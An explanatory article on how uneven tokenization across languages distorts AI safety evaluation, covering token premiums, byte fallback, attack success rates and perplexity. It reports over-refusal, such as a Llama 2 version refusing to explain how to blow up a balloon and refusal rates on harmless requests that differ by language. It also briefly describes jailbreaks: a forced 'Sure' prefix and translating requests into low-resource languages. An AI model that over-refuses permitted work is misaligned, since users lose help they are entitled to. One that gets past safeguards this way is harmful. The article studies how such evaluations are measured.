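# How uneven tokenization across languages distorts AI safety evaluation

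## How tokenizers split text and how safety tests score models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read and write text in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a character or a byte. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

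The same content can take several times as many tokens in one language as in another. This affects cost and speed, and it can also affect safety tests. Developers and outside researchers test whether models refuse dangerous requests, increasingly in many languages, and several of the usual measurements depend on token counts. Safety scores in Telugu and English may therefore measure different things, even if every request in the Telugu test is a faithful translation.

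### Building a vocabulary

Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE), a file-compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to language. BPE starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and then repeats the process. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the designer decides beforehand how many merges to allow.

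The demonstration program in their paper trains on a text with only four different words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. No pair appears more often than e and s, which occur together nine times, so the program merges them first. It then adds t and an end-of-word marker, making the ending "est" one symbol. The next merges produce "lo" and "low". The program stops after ten merges, when "newest" and "low" are single tokens and "widest" is still in three pieces (wi, d, est). "Lower", the rarest word, is split into "low", e, r and the end marker because the program stops before merging any pair in its ending.

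Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, but strings compete for merges in the same way, including across languages. If nearly all the training text is English, nearly all the merges go to English strings. A language that makes up a tiny share of the text gets few or none, so its words stay split into small pieces.

The size of a tokenizer's starting pieces depends on how computers store text. UTF-8, the encoding of almost every web page, uses one to four bytes per character. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, while Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic letters take two. Most characters in the scripts of South and Southeast Asia take three, as do Chinese characters and the letters of Amharic. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* that a vocabulary that began with every Unicode character would need over 130,000 entries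 before the first merge. There are only 256 possible bytes, so many current tokenizers start from bytes and merge them into longer pieces.

Building tokens from bytes rather than letters makes no difference for English, where each letter is one byte, but it makes a large difference for Hindi. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) gives the example of the Devanagari letter न, which UTF-8 stores as the three bytes E0, A4 and A8. It takes two merges to turn those bytes into one token. If the training text contains too little Devanagari, neither merge happens, and every letter takes three tokens. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) reports the same result for short words in Ol Chiki, a script of eastern India, and Tifinagh, a script of North Africa, even with a vocabulary of about 64,000 entries. One Ol Chiki fragment of 24 characters took 63 tokens.

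Some tokenizers instead build their vocabulary from whole characters and keep 256 single-byte tokens for characters the vocabulary lacks. This is byte fallback in the strict sense. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma 3 work this way, while OpenAI's models, Qwen and Llama 3 start from bytes. In the paper's example, Gemma 3's tokenizer has no entry for a many-eyed letter O that occurs in a single 15th-century manuscript, so it produces three tokens, one per byte. Researchers often use "byte fallback" for both designs, because an unfamiliar character ends up as raw bytes either way.

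Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, counted the bytes left over from split characters in the output of the tokenizer for Qwen3.8, a Chinese model. These bytes made up 0.003% of the tokens in Russian web text, 0.44% in Chinese and 45% in Amharic. The rate depends on what the tokenizer's vocabulary covers. On the same sample of Georgian text, it was 0.64% with Qwen3.8's tokenizer and 45% with the tokenizer of another Chinese model, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash.

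When a tokenizer lacks a character, it either inserts an "unknown" marker or, if it has byte fallback, splits the character into raw bytes. The marker erases the original character, but a routine check will catch it. Byte fallback preserves the text, but nothing in the software warns the user when a language is split mostly into bytes. *Efficiency Measured in English* (Pramod, 2026) examined how the tokenizer of TinyLlama, a small open model, handles Odia, a language of eastern India. Raw bytes made up 93.6% of the tokens, and there were no unknown markers. A safety test in Odia would run on such a model without any sign of this problem.

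### One greeting in three scripts

When OpenAI released its model GPT-4o with a new tokenizer, it published *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), which shows the same short greeting in 20 languages and the number of tokens it takes under the old and new tokenizers. In the greeting, the model introduces itself by name and adds a polite phrase. The table gives the opening words in three of the languages and the token counts for the whole greeting.

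| Language | Opening words | Tokens, older tokenizer | Tokens, GPT-4o's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Hello, my name is GPT-4o. | 27 | 24 |
| Hindi | नमस्ते, मेरा नाम जीपीटी-4o है। | 90 | 31 |
| Telugu | నమస్కారము, నా పేరు జీపీటీ-4o. | 159 | 45 |

The Telugu greeting needs almost six times as many tokens as the English one under the older tokenizer, and a little less than twice as many under the newer one. This ratio is called the token premium. The Telugu text is the same in both columns, so the improvement comes entirely from the vocabulary. However, one greeting is a tiny sample, and OpenAI picked the languages to represent its new tokenizer's compression.

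The comparison makes sense only because the greeting is parallel text, meaning the same content in several languages, usually by translation. Counting tokens per word would be a poor substitute because words carry different amounts of meaning in different languages, and some languages, such as Thai, don't put spaces between words. Ahia and colleagues used FLORES-200 for their own measurements, a collection of sentences translated into over 200 languages, so that differences in token counts could not come from differences in content.

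### From a harmful request to a percentage

Most tests of whether a chatbot will help with something dangerous have the same three stages, which *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes. The tester first prepares requests for things that a public model should not provide, such as help with cybercrime or harassment. The model then answers each request. Finally, a judge decides whether each response contains the forbidden content. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the judge decides that it does. If 200 requests lead to 30 successes, the ASR is 15%. A lower ASR is usually taken to mean that the model is safer.

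In the notation of HarmBench,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here y is a harmful behaviour, x₁ to x_N are the requests meant to elicit it, f_T(x_i) is the model's response to x_i, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The subscript T is the number of tokens the model generates, which HarmBench sets to 512 for every request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also lists the maximum number of tokens among the settings of the system under test, along with others such as the developer's standing instructions to the model.

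Testers may state a harmful request plainly or use a jailbreak, which is a change to the request or to the model's settings that aims to get past the model's safeguards. A simple jailbreak is to tell the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic "Sure". Translation can also be a jailbreak. According to *PowerBench* (2026), researchers showed in 2023 that GPT-4 would answer requests in low-resource languages that it refused in English. Low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models, often need many tokens as well, but not always. Ahia and colleagues found that text in low-resource languages written in Latin script was split less than text in some higher-resource languages written in other scripts.

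A judge decides which responses count as successes in the formula. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another language model. Under HarmBench's criterion, an attack succeeds if the model carried out the harmful behaviour or clearly tried to, so a program for recording someone's keystrokes counts even if the code doesn't work. This criterion is meant to measure the model's safeguards separately from its skill. A cruder rule, keyword matching, counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if the response is harmless because the model misunderstood the request or wrote nonsense. The choice of judge can largely determine the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ASR for requests in low-resource languages of 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a model judge.

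A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests, and that this assumption is increasingly in doubt. A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero, the best possible score, but would be useless. Testers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *XSTest* (2023), an early test of over-refusal, includes safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones. For example, a version of Llama 2 would not explain how to "blow up a balloon", saying the question was not meaningful.

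*PowerBench* notes that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more safe ones. The same trade-off can appear between two versions of one developer's model. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor in coding tests related to cybersecurity, but also over-refused more.

Over-refusal also varies by language, and the pattern differs between models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports refusal rates for harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. The open model Olmo refused 44.8% of them in Arabic and 6.5% in Amharic, while Llama refused 7.1% in Arabic and 25.0% in Amharic, so neither language consistently leads to more refusals. A low ASR in a language is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the model refuses harmless requests in that language.

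### Where token counts enter the test

Token counts can affect a test of this kind, or one of its close relatives, in four places.

1. Some tests never ask for a response. The tester gives the model a finished sentence, perhaps one expressing a stereotype, and records how probable the model finds it. The model arrives at that probability by multiplying one factor per token, so the number of tokens goes straight into the score, and it goes in again if the tester averages over tokens.

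2. A test that does ask for a response normally caps its length. At 27 tokens each, 512 tokens hold the English greeting almost 19 times over. The Telugu greeting, at 159 tokens under the same older tokenizer, fits about three times. The limit on the model's output is equal in tokens and very unequal in content, and Mazeika and colleagues found that changing it could alter some ASRs by up to 30% even in a single language.

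3. A judge that is itself a language model can read only so many tokens, and its tokenizer need not be the one that the tested model uses. Pramod calculates that TinyLlama's window of 2,048 tokens holds 1,528 words in Latin script but 91 words of Kannada, a language of southern India. Current judges have far larger windows. The same arithmetic applies, though, wherever a test clips a response to a fixed number of tokens before the judge reads it.

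4. The tested model has to process the request itself, and a sentence in raw bytes is longer and has no ready-made word units. This might make a harmful request harder to recognise. There is some evidence that recognition is not the main obstacle. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that researchers could tell harmful from harmless requests by the model's internal activity, far better than chance in all 23 languages they tried, even where the model failed to refuse.

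If a token limit cuts off a Telugu response before the harmful part, the low score is a measurement error. But the model has a real weakness if heavy splitting leads it to answer a request that it would refuse in English, and people who write in that language can exploit this weakness or be harmed by it.

It is often hard to tell from a published score alone how much of a difference between two languages comes from the model and how much from the way it was measured. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four open models on 100 prompts in English and in Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused all of them in English and 7% in Somali. Gemma-2-9B, which refused most often in Somali, still fell from 100% to 60%. Somali uses the Latin alphabet, so byte fallback is very unlikely to explain the drop, although a tokenizer may well split Somali words into more pieces than English ones. The drop looks like a real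 weakness in the models, but refusal rates don't show how many of the Somali answers contained anything harmful, or how often the model had understood the request.

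## How many more tokens some languages need, and why

The token premiums for OpenAI's greeting are based on one short text. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) introduced the token premium as a measure for parallel text of any length in any two languages, although researchers nearly always compare with English.

Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, gives raw counts from which a reader can work out a premium. The corpus, NTREX-128, holds 1,997 English news sentences and professional translations of them. Tekken, the tokenizer of the French developer Mistral, splits the English sentences into 53,975 tokens and the French ones into 70,724, so

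$$P_{\text{Tekken}}(\text{French}) = \frac{70{,}724}{53{,}975} \approx 1.31$$

The same news takes 31% more tokens in French. In general, for a tokenizer T and a text of n sentences in a language L,

$$P_T(L) = \frac{t_T(L_1) + \dots + t_T(L_n)}{t_T(E_1) + \dots + t_T(E_n)}$$

where L₁ to L_n are the sentences in that language, E₁ to E_n are their English versions, and t_T counts the tokens in a sentence.

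This formula adds up all the tokens before dividing. Some researchers instead average the ratios for individual sentences, as Churchill and Skiena (2026) do in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*. The two methods can give different results. Suppose one sentence takes 10 tokens in English and 30 in another language, and a longer sentence takes 40 in English and 60 in the other language. The average of the ratios is 2.25, but the ratio of the totals is 1.8, because averaging gives the short sentence as much weight as the long one.

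A premium can also look low because the tokenizer uses many tokens for English. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) found a premium of only 1.07 for Marathi with the tokenizer of Sarvam-1, an Indian model. But that tokenizer needs 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o's does, and Marathi's premium is 1.25 when measured against GPT-4o's English count. The premium also doesn't show when one model needs more tokens than another for every language. Serval found an ordinary French premium of 1.45 for the newest Claude models, but the English corpus took about 84,000 tokens with those models, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 with others.

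### Other counts, and where they break down

The corpus token count is the total number of tokens in a parallel text. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this count without dividing it by the English count. The count ranks languages in the same order as the premium.

Part of a premium comes from the length of the text. The French translations in Serval's corpus have 1.18 times as many characters as the English originals, a length premium of 1.18. Tekken also uses 1.11 times as many tokens per character for French, and multiplying the two gives 1.31 again. With Llama 3's tokenizer, the length premium is the same, but the ratio of tokens per character is 1.33 and the total is 1.58. Serval uses this calculation to break down the premium rather than to explain its causes, since another translator might have written shorter French.

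The byte premium compares how many bytes the two versions take to store. Petrov and colleagues measured it with ByT5, a model that reads raw UTF-8 bytes. It was 3.51 for Burmese and 3.94 for Shan, a language of Myanmar, but 0.93 for Chinese, whose characters take three bytes each but carry a lot of meaning. A token premium can be far higher than the byte premium, as with Shan, whose token premium was about 15 under GPT-4's tokenizer. That tokenizer fits nearly five bytes of English into each token, but the two premiums imply that it fits only about 1.3 bytes of Shan.

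Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is a popular measure but often a misleading one for comparing languages. Arnett and colleagues avoid it because linguists have no agreed definition of a word. They cite a single Eastern Canadian Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". If a tokenizer split that word into six tokens and gave the English sentence one token per word, both would use six tokens, but fertility would be six times as high for the Inuktitut.

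For languages that don't put spaces between words, measured fertility depends on what the researcher counts as a unit. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) counts each Thai or Chinese character as a unit and reports 0.37 tokens per unit for Thai with Gemma 3's tokenizer. English has 1.3 tokens per word under an OpenAI tokenizer. Gubler warns against comparing these values across languages, since doing so could suggest that Thai needs fewer tokens than English. Gubler's lowest value for Chinese is also below one, whereas *Beyond Fertility* (2025) reports that Chinese has the highest fertility in its sample. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) leaves fertility undefined for Thai, Khmer, Lao and Burmese and gives tokens per 100 characters instead, which seems the right decision. Word counts can be unreliable even when a language uses spaces, and *The African Language Tax*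 (2026) flags this problem for Ethiopic script and for languages such as Kinyarwanda that build long words from many parts.

The terminology is also confusing. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) defines a "token fertility ratio" that is the token premium computed sentence by sentence, so it is safer to check a measure's formula than to rely on its name.

A tokenizer that discards text can have a misleadingly low premium. Churchill and Skiena report that T5, an older Google model, needs only 0.29 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English. This is almost certainly because T5 replaces most of the Chinese text with "unknown" markers, each of which can stand for a long run of characters. Churchill and Skiena suggest instead that T5's vocabulary took in many Chinese characters, but their own breakdown shows that it contains just ten characters that take three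 bytes in UTF-8, and nearly all Chinese characters in ordinary use take three.

Petrov and colleagues guarded against this by leaving out any language in which more than 10% of the characters became unknown. For Flan-T5, a later version of T5, that removed 42% of the languages. Regmi and colleagues use a stricter check, in which they turn the tokens back into text and count the missing characters. They found that the tokenizer of NLLB-200, a translation model, loses 0.2% of the characters in Nepali. Tokenizers that start from bytes, which include most of those in current chatbots, cannot lose characters in this way.

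### From 15 times to about two, with exceptions

Petrov and colleagues used FLORES-200 to compare token counts across languages for the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared in 2023. Portuguese had one of the lowest ratios, needing about 1.5 times as many tokens as English, while Bulgarian needed 2.6 times as many, Arabic 3 times and Shan 15 times. In the same year, Ahia and colleagues found ratios of up to five with this tokenizer in a smaller set of languages, with Telugu and Georgian among the worst. They also found that most of the Telugu and Amharic articles in a summarisation test left no room for even one worked example within the 4,096 tokens ChatGPT could then handle at once.

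OpenAI's next tokenizer, introduced with GPT-4o, doubled the vocabulary from about 100,000 entries to 200,000. Arimbur and colleagues compared the two tokenizers on 2,009 sentences in 25 combinations of Indian language and script. The median premium fell from 4.98 to 1.82, with Hindi going from 4.78 to 1.57 and Malayalam from 8.94 to 1.95. Odia fell only from 12.48 to 5.01, and Santali in Ol Chiki script rose from 12.76 to 13.72. Santali's high premium is avoidable, since the tokenizer of Sarvam-30B, built for Indian languages, needs 1.81 times as many tokens for Santali as for English and stays at or below 2.5 for all 25 combinations.

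Developers often keep a tokenizer through several generations of models, so token counts can stay useful after a model is replaced. Arimbur and colleagues found that GPT-5 uses GPT-4o's tokenizer and that DeepSeek V4 has the same vocabulary as V3. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) also counts GPT-5.4's tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, and reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the open model Apertus share the Tekken tokenizer with Mistral. Anthropic did change its tokenizer, and Claude Opus 4.7 and later models use roughly 30% more tokens than earlier ones for the same text. Anthropic doesn't publish the tokenizer, so researchers have to get counts from its token-counting service.

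The table combines these findings with Serval's premiums on the news corpus.

| Tokenizer | Models that use it | French | Chinese | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o200k | GPT-4o, GPT-5 family, gpt-oss | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 2.63 | 8.50 |
| Qwen3 | Qwen3 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 and V4 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 2.90 | 6.46 |
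| Gemma 3 | Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| Tekken | Mistral Large 3, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Apertus | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 14.32 |
| Claude generation 5 | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 | 1.45 | 1.15 | not measured | not measured |

Chinese is close to parity with English on several tokenizers, and DeepSeek's needs fewer tokens for Chinese than for English. The premium for Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, ranges from 2.43 to 14.32, so a Khmer test can compare models whose premiums differ almost sixfold. Tekken has the lowest premium in the table for French and the highest for Khmer, so no single ranking of tokenizers from fair to unfair holds for every language. Khmer is an extreme case, though. Across the 124 translations that Serval counted, the median premium was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer.

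Serval compared token counts for the regional languages of France using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which exists in hundreds of languages. Breton and Corsican needed about twice as many tokens as English, and Walloon and Tahitian needed even more. Tahitian writers often mark the glottal stop with an apostrophe, and tokenizers tend to split words there. Serval treats these figures as rough estimates because the declaration is one short document and nobody checked that the versions match sentence by sentence.

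In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) tested seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024 on 27 articles of the same declaration in 31 languages. Amharic needed 9.99 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer and 6.76 times as many with GPT-4o's. With Qwen2.5's it needed only 3.83 times as many, even though that tokenizer has a smaller vocabulary than GPT-4o's. The South American languages Guarani, Quechua and Aymara needed between 1.6 and 2.7 times as many tokens as English with the six tokenizers meant for worldwide use.

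Câmara reports a premium of 3.56 for Vietnamese with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but Churchill and Skiena found 1.50 with the same tokenizer on FLORES-200. The difference between legal language and encyclopedia text probably doesn't explain a gap that large. The way accents are encoded may contribute. Unicode allows an accented letter to be a single character or a plain letter followed by separate marks, and the two look identical on screen but produce different tokens. Serval and Regmi and colleagues converted all their texts to the single-character form before counting, but Câmara doesn't mention doing so. Whatever the cause, evaluators should be cautious about applying a premium from one corpus to the prompts in a safety test.

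The subject matter can also change the premium. Roy and colleagues translated 120 snippets of Python tutoring but kept error names and code in English, as programmers do. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the longer Bengali snippets had an average premium of 1.50, but the ones written mostly in Bengali script averaged 1.79. A harmful request full of English technical terms would probably also have a lower premium than ordinary prose in the same language.

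### What a larger vocabulary can and cannot do

The improvement since 2023 comes more from which strings get vocabulary entries than from how many entries there are. In the table above, Qwen3's tokenizer has about 152,000 entries and a Hindi premium of 4.56, while Tekken has 131,072 entries and a premium of 1.84. Gubler reaches the same conclusion from seven tokenizers. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with 164,000 entries, averages only 3.19 bytes per token across languages because so much of its vocabulary is Chinese, while OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 200,000, averages 4.25.

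*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* provides a cleaner comparison because its tokenizer has the same vocabulary size as Tekken. On 11 Indian languages, its tokenizer needs an average of 2.84 tokens per word, while Tekken needs 4.87. Tokens per word, or fertility, is a fair measure here because both tokenizers encode the same sentences in the same languages.

If a language's premium depends on its vocabulary entries, a developer might lower it by adding more text in that language to the tokenizer's training data. Serval tried this with French, holding the vocabulary at 50,000 entries and the total amount of text constant. Raising the French share from zero to 25% cut the premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising the share from 25% to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. At the highest French share tested, the premium fell to about 0.75, but only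 because English needed so many more tokens.

The language mix explains much of the difference in token counts, at least for a language like French that shares an alphabet with English, but not all of it. Ahia and colleagues trained tokenizers on parallel text, so every language had the same content, and token counts still differed between languages at every vocabulary size from 5,000 to 50,000.

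### Identical tokenizers, unequal results

Arnett and colleagues removed competition between languages by training about 7,000 single-language tokenizers, covering 97 languages. Within each comparison, the tokenizers had the same algorithm, vocabulary size and amount of training text (300 megabytes). They then counted the tokens each one needed for the FLORES-200 sentences in its own language. The counts varied widely, though they should have been nearly equal if premiums came only from English crowding out other languages.

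The researchers looked for properties that predicted which languages had high token counts. With a vocabulary of 65,536 entries, the best single predictor was the similarity between the training text and the test sentences, which accounted for 24% of the variation between languages. The average length of the tokens in use accounted for 17%, and the proportion of spaces in the text for 16%. A model that combined the predictors accounted for only 30%.

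Arnett and colleagues lowered token counts by about 1% when they trained new tokenizers on parallel text for English and seven of the languages with the highest counts, including Khmer, Burmese, Japanese and Maltese. The result for similarity had suggested this remedy, because texts from the web vary in quality and topic, and some languages may have had training data that was less like FLORES.

Similarity between the training and test texts predicted the premiums well, but giving every language the same content left the premiums almost unchanged. The researchers measured similarity by the number of different tokens the texts shared, and they acknowledge that this may partly reflect how varied the tokens are rather than how alike the texts are. The new tokenizers also did not score significantly higher on this measure, so the experiment may not have increased similarity as intended.

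The effect of spaces on token counts is easier to explain. Before merging anything, most tokenizers cut the text into chunks, usually at spaces and punctuation, in a step called pre-tokenization. They then merge only within chunks, so a text can never have fewer tokens than chunks, however large the vocabulary. Languages that use many short words to express the same content have more chunks and therefore a higher minimum token count.

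The rule for cutting text into chunks breaks up words much more in some scripts. Devanagari, Thai and many other scripts of South and Southeast Asia write most vowels as signs attached to a consonant, and Unicode does not class these signs as letters. The rule that GPT-2 used, and that many later tokenizers copied, defines a word as an unbroken run of letters, so it breaks a word at every vowel sign. The Nepali word नेपाली ("Nepali") has six characters, three of which are vowel signs, and the rule cuts it into six chunks that no merge can rejoin.

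Regmi and colleagues discovered this when they kept adding Nepali text to a tokenizer's training data and its token counts barely improved. They calculated that the rule forces at least 4.67 tokens per Nepali word, before any training. A tokenizer trained with the rule needed 4.78. Raising the Nepali share of the data from 5% to 95% changed the number of tokens per word by 1.7%. With a rule that treats vowel marks as part of the word, the same change in data changed it by 33.9%, and a tokenizer trained on half Nepali and half English needed 1.58 tokens per word.

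The repair is one small edit that GPT-4o's tokenizer already includes, which probably explains some of its improvement on Indian languages. But Regmi and colleagues looked at the most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and found the older rule in 63.3% of those they could classify. Many of those models may never be given text in an affected script. The repair is also not enough on its own. DeepSeek-V3 has a suitable rule and still needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to the small amount of Devanagari in its training text.

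Script also matters because some scripts need more bytes per character, as the earlier example of n showed, but a language in Latin script can still have a high premium. In the tutoring snippets of Roy and colleagues, Yoruba, a Nigerian language in Latin script, had a premium of 2.37 with GPT-4o's tokenizer, compared with 1.56 for Bengali, which isn't written in Latin script. The Yoruba snippets were machine-translated, so the exact figure is doubtful, but Yoruba also has the higher premium in Câmara's professionally translated text, at 3.14 compared with 1.69 for Bengali. Yoruba marks tones and some vowels with accents and dots that may be rare in the text used to train tokenizers. Mizo, an Indian language in Latin script with little text on the web, needs about twice as many tokens as English on every tokenizer that Arimbur and colleagues tried.

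### Fairer tokenizers and their costs

Larger vocabularies lowered token counts in Arnett and colleagues' experiments, but the spread between languages was not significantly smaller at the largest vocabulary size than at the smallest. Giving each language its own vocabulary size did narrow the gaps. For every language, the researchers fitted a curve of token count against vocabulary size and used it to find the size at which the test sentences would take about 56,000 tokens. With these sizes, the variance between languages was about 15% of the variance at a uniform size. However, some languages need many more entries than others, and in a shared vocabulary of fixed size, giving more entries to one language leaves fewer for the rest.

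Arnett and colleagues also tried allowing merges across spaces, so that a frequent phrase can become a single token. This method, SuperBPE, gave lower average token counts and a smaller spread at every vocabulary size they tested. Languages with more spaces still had higher counts at most vocabulary sizes, and differences due to text length and bytes per character persisted even with both remedies. They did not train any language models on these tokenizers, and they suggest that very long tokens could hurt a model by leaving it less computation for each piece of content.

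*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) builds the vocabulary by basing each merge on the language that is currently compressed worst, instead of always merging the most frequent pair overall. Before each merge, the algorithm uses a small parallel corpus to measure how well the current vocabulary compresses each language. It then finds the most frequent pair in the worst-compressed language's training text and merges that pair everywhere. The large training corpus needs language labels but doesn't have to be parallel.

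This procedure can get stuck on a language that has no useful merges left, perhaps because its tokens already match the chunks from pre-tokenization. That language stays the worst-compressed and would be selected for every further merge. One variant therefore limits how often the same language can be selected within a recent stretch of merges. Another makes the first merges in the ordinary way and then switches to the fairer criterion, which gives up less overall compression.

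Foroutan and colleagues measured inequality between languages with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes and which is zero when every language needs the same number of tokens for the same content. Their new tokenizers lowered it by up to 89% compared with ordinary byte-pair encoding, with a negligible loss of overall compression. Models trained with these tokenizers showed no systematic drop in performance on 12 multilingual benchmarks. This is the best evidence among the remedies discussed here that tokenization can be made fairer without reducing model quality, although those benchmarks don't show whether safety behaviour changes.

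When vocabulary size is fixed, reducing the number of tokens one language needs usually increases the number another needs. In experiments by Regmi and colleagues, fixing the treatment of another language's vowel signs made English 1.6% to 2.4% longer, because merges that had gone to English now went to whole words in the other language. The tradeoff is larger for Serval's French prototype, which needs 12.9% fewer tokens than Tekken for French news, but 30% more for Spanish, 38% more for German and more than twice as many for Chinese.

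All of these methods require a new vocabulary, and a model learns its vocabulary during training, so they do little for models already in use. Churchill and Skiena tried adding single tokens for missing characters to a small version of Llama without retraining it. They used the model's internal activity to estimate what each new token should represent. In 12 low-resource languages, the model's final internal states were often similar before and after the change, but this doesn't show that its answers stay the same. Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokenizer, and the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43.

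## Why perplexity and similar scores cannot be compared across languages

When a safety test scores how well a model predicts an existing text, the model can make several times as many predictions for a text in Hindi or Khmer as for the same text in English. How this affects the score depends on what the tester divides the total log-probability by.

### One sum, five scores

These scores all start from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token the model was certain of adds nothing. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.69 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Adding up the surprisal of every token in a sentence, t₁ to t_n, gives the sentence-level surprisal:

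$$S = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The other common scores divide this sum by a measure of the text's length. In the table, n is the number of tokens, b the number of bytes and c the number of characters. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. Lower scores are better in every row.

| Score | Formula | Divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level surprisal | S | nothing |
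| Token-level surprisal | S / n | tokens |
| Perplexity | exp(S / n) | tokens, before taking the exponential |
| Bits per byte | S / (b × ln 2) | bytes |
| Bits per character | S / (c × ln 2) | characters |

Researchers use the name "negative log-likelihood" for both S and S / n, so it is worth checking which one a paper means.

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Suppose a model assigns a total surprisal of 60 nats to a request in each of two languages. If the first version has 20 tokens, the average is 3 nats per token and the perplexity is exp(3), or about 20. If the second has 60 tokens, the average is 1 nat per token and the perplexity is about 2.7. The model assigns both versions the same probability, but the lower perplexity makes it seem far better at predicting the second language.

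The total surprisal can stay the same while the number of tokens triples, because the pieces of a split character share its surprisal. The Devanagari letter न, for example, has three bytes (E0, A4 and A8). The first byte is the same for every Devanagari letter and the second is always A4 or A5, so a model that has recognised the script can predict the first almost with certainty and the second easily. Most of the uncertainty is in the third byte. The average surprisal over the three tokens is therefore much lower than the surprisal of the whole letter, even though the model has learned nothing more about Hindi.

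*Apples to Apples?* (2026), a comparison of these metrics, reports results for the original GPT-2, a model trained on English, on the same FLORES-200 sentences in four languages. The last column of the table shows the number of tokens per sentence implied by the paper's figures.

| Language | Perplexity | Sentence-level surprisal (nats) | Tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.77 | 99 | about 25 |
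| Chinese | 32.83 | 278 | about 80 |
| Arabic | 12.22 | 251 | about 100 |
| Russian | 9.45 | 249 | about 110 |

When choosing between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, GPT-2 was right 97% of the time in English and 43% in Russian. Guessing would give 50%. Yet by perplexity, GPT-2 is best at Russian and worst at English. Sentence-level surprisal instead ranks English first by a wide margin.

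Russian gets such a low perplexity because GPT-2 processes it nearly letter by letter. A program that assigned equal probability to each of the 33 letters of the Russian alphabet would have a perplexity of 33 per letter. That is already lower than GPT-2's perplexity on English, where it predicts the next word or word fragment from a vocabulary of about 50,000.

### Dividing by bytes or characters

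Bits per byte and bits per character don't depend on the tokenizer, so they can be used to compare two models on the same text. They can't be compared across languages, because the same content takes a different number of bytes or characters in each language. Burmese has a byte premium of about 3.5, meaning that a text takes about 3.5 times as many bytes in Burmese as in English. If a model assigned the same probability to the Burmese and English versions of a text, its bits per byte would be about 3.5 times lower, and so better, in Burmese.

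Chinese has the opposite problem when scores are calculated per character. Its translations are short, so the same total surprisal is spread over fewer characters and bits per character comes out high. Spelling also affects the score. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) repeats an example from earlier work: the word for a coup has three characters in Czech, "puč", and six in German, "putsch". *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) warns that character-level perplexity underestimates how hard it is to model languages such as Inuktitut, which build very long words.

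Another score, mean reciprocal rank, is based on the correct token's rank in the model's list of guesses rather than its probability. First place counts as 1, second as 1/2, tenth as 1/10, and the score is the average over tokens. A model with a larger vocabulary has more wrong tokens that could rank above the correct one, so it tends to score worse.

### Fifty small models

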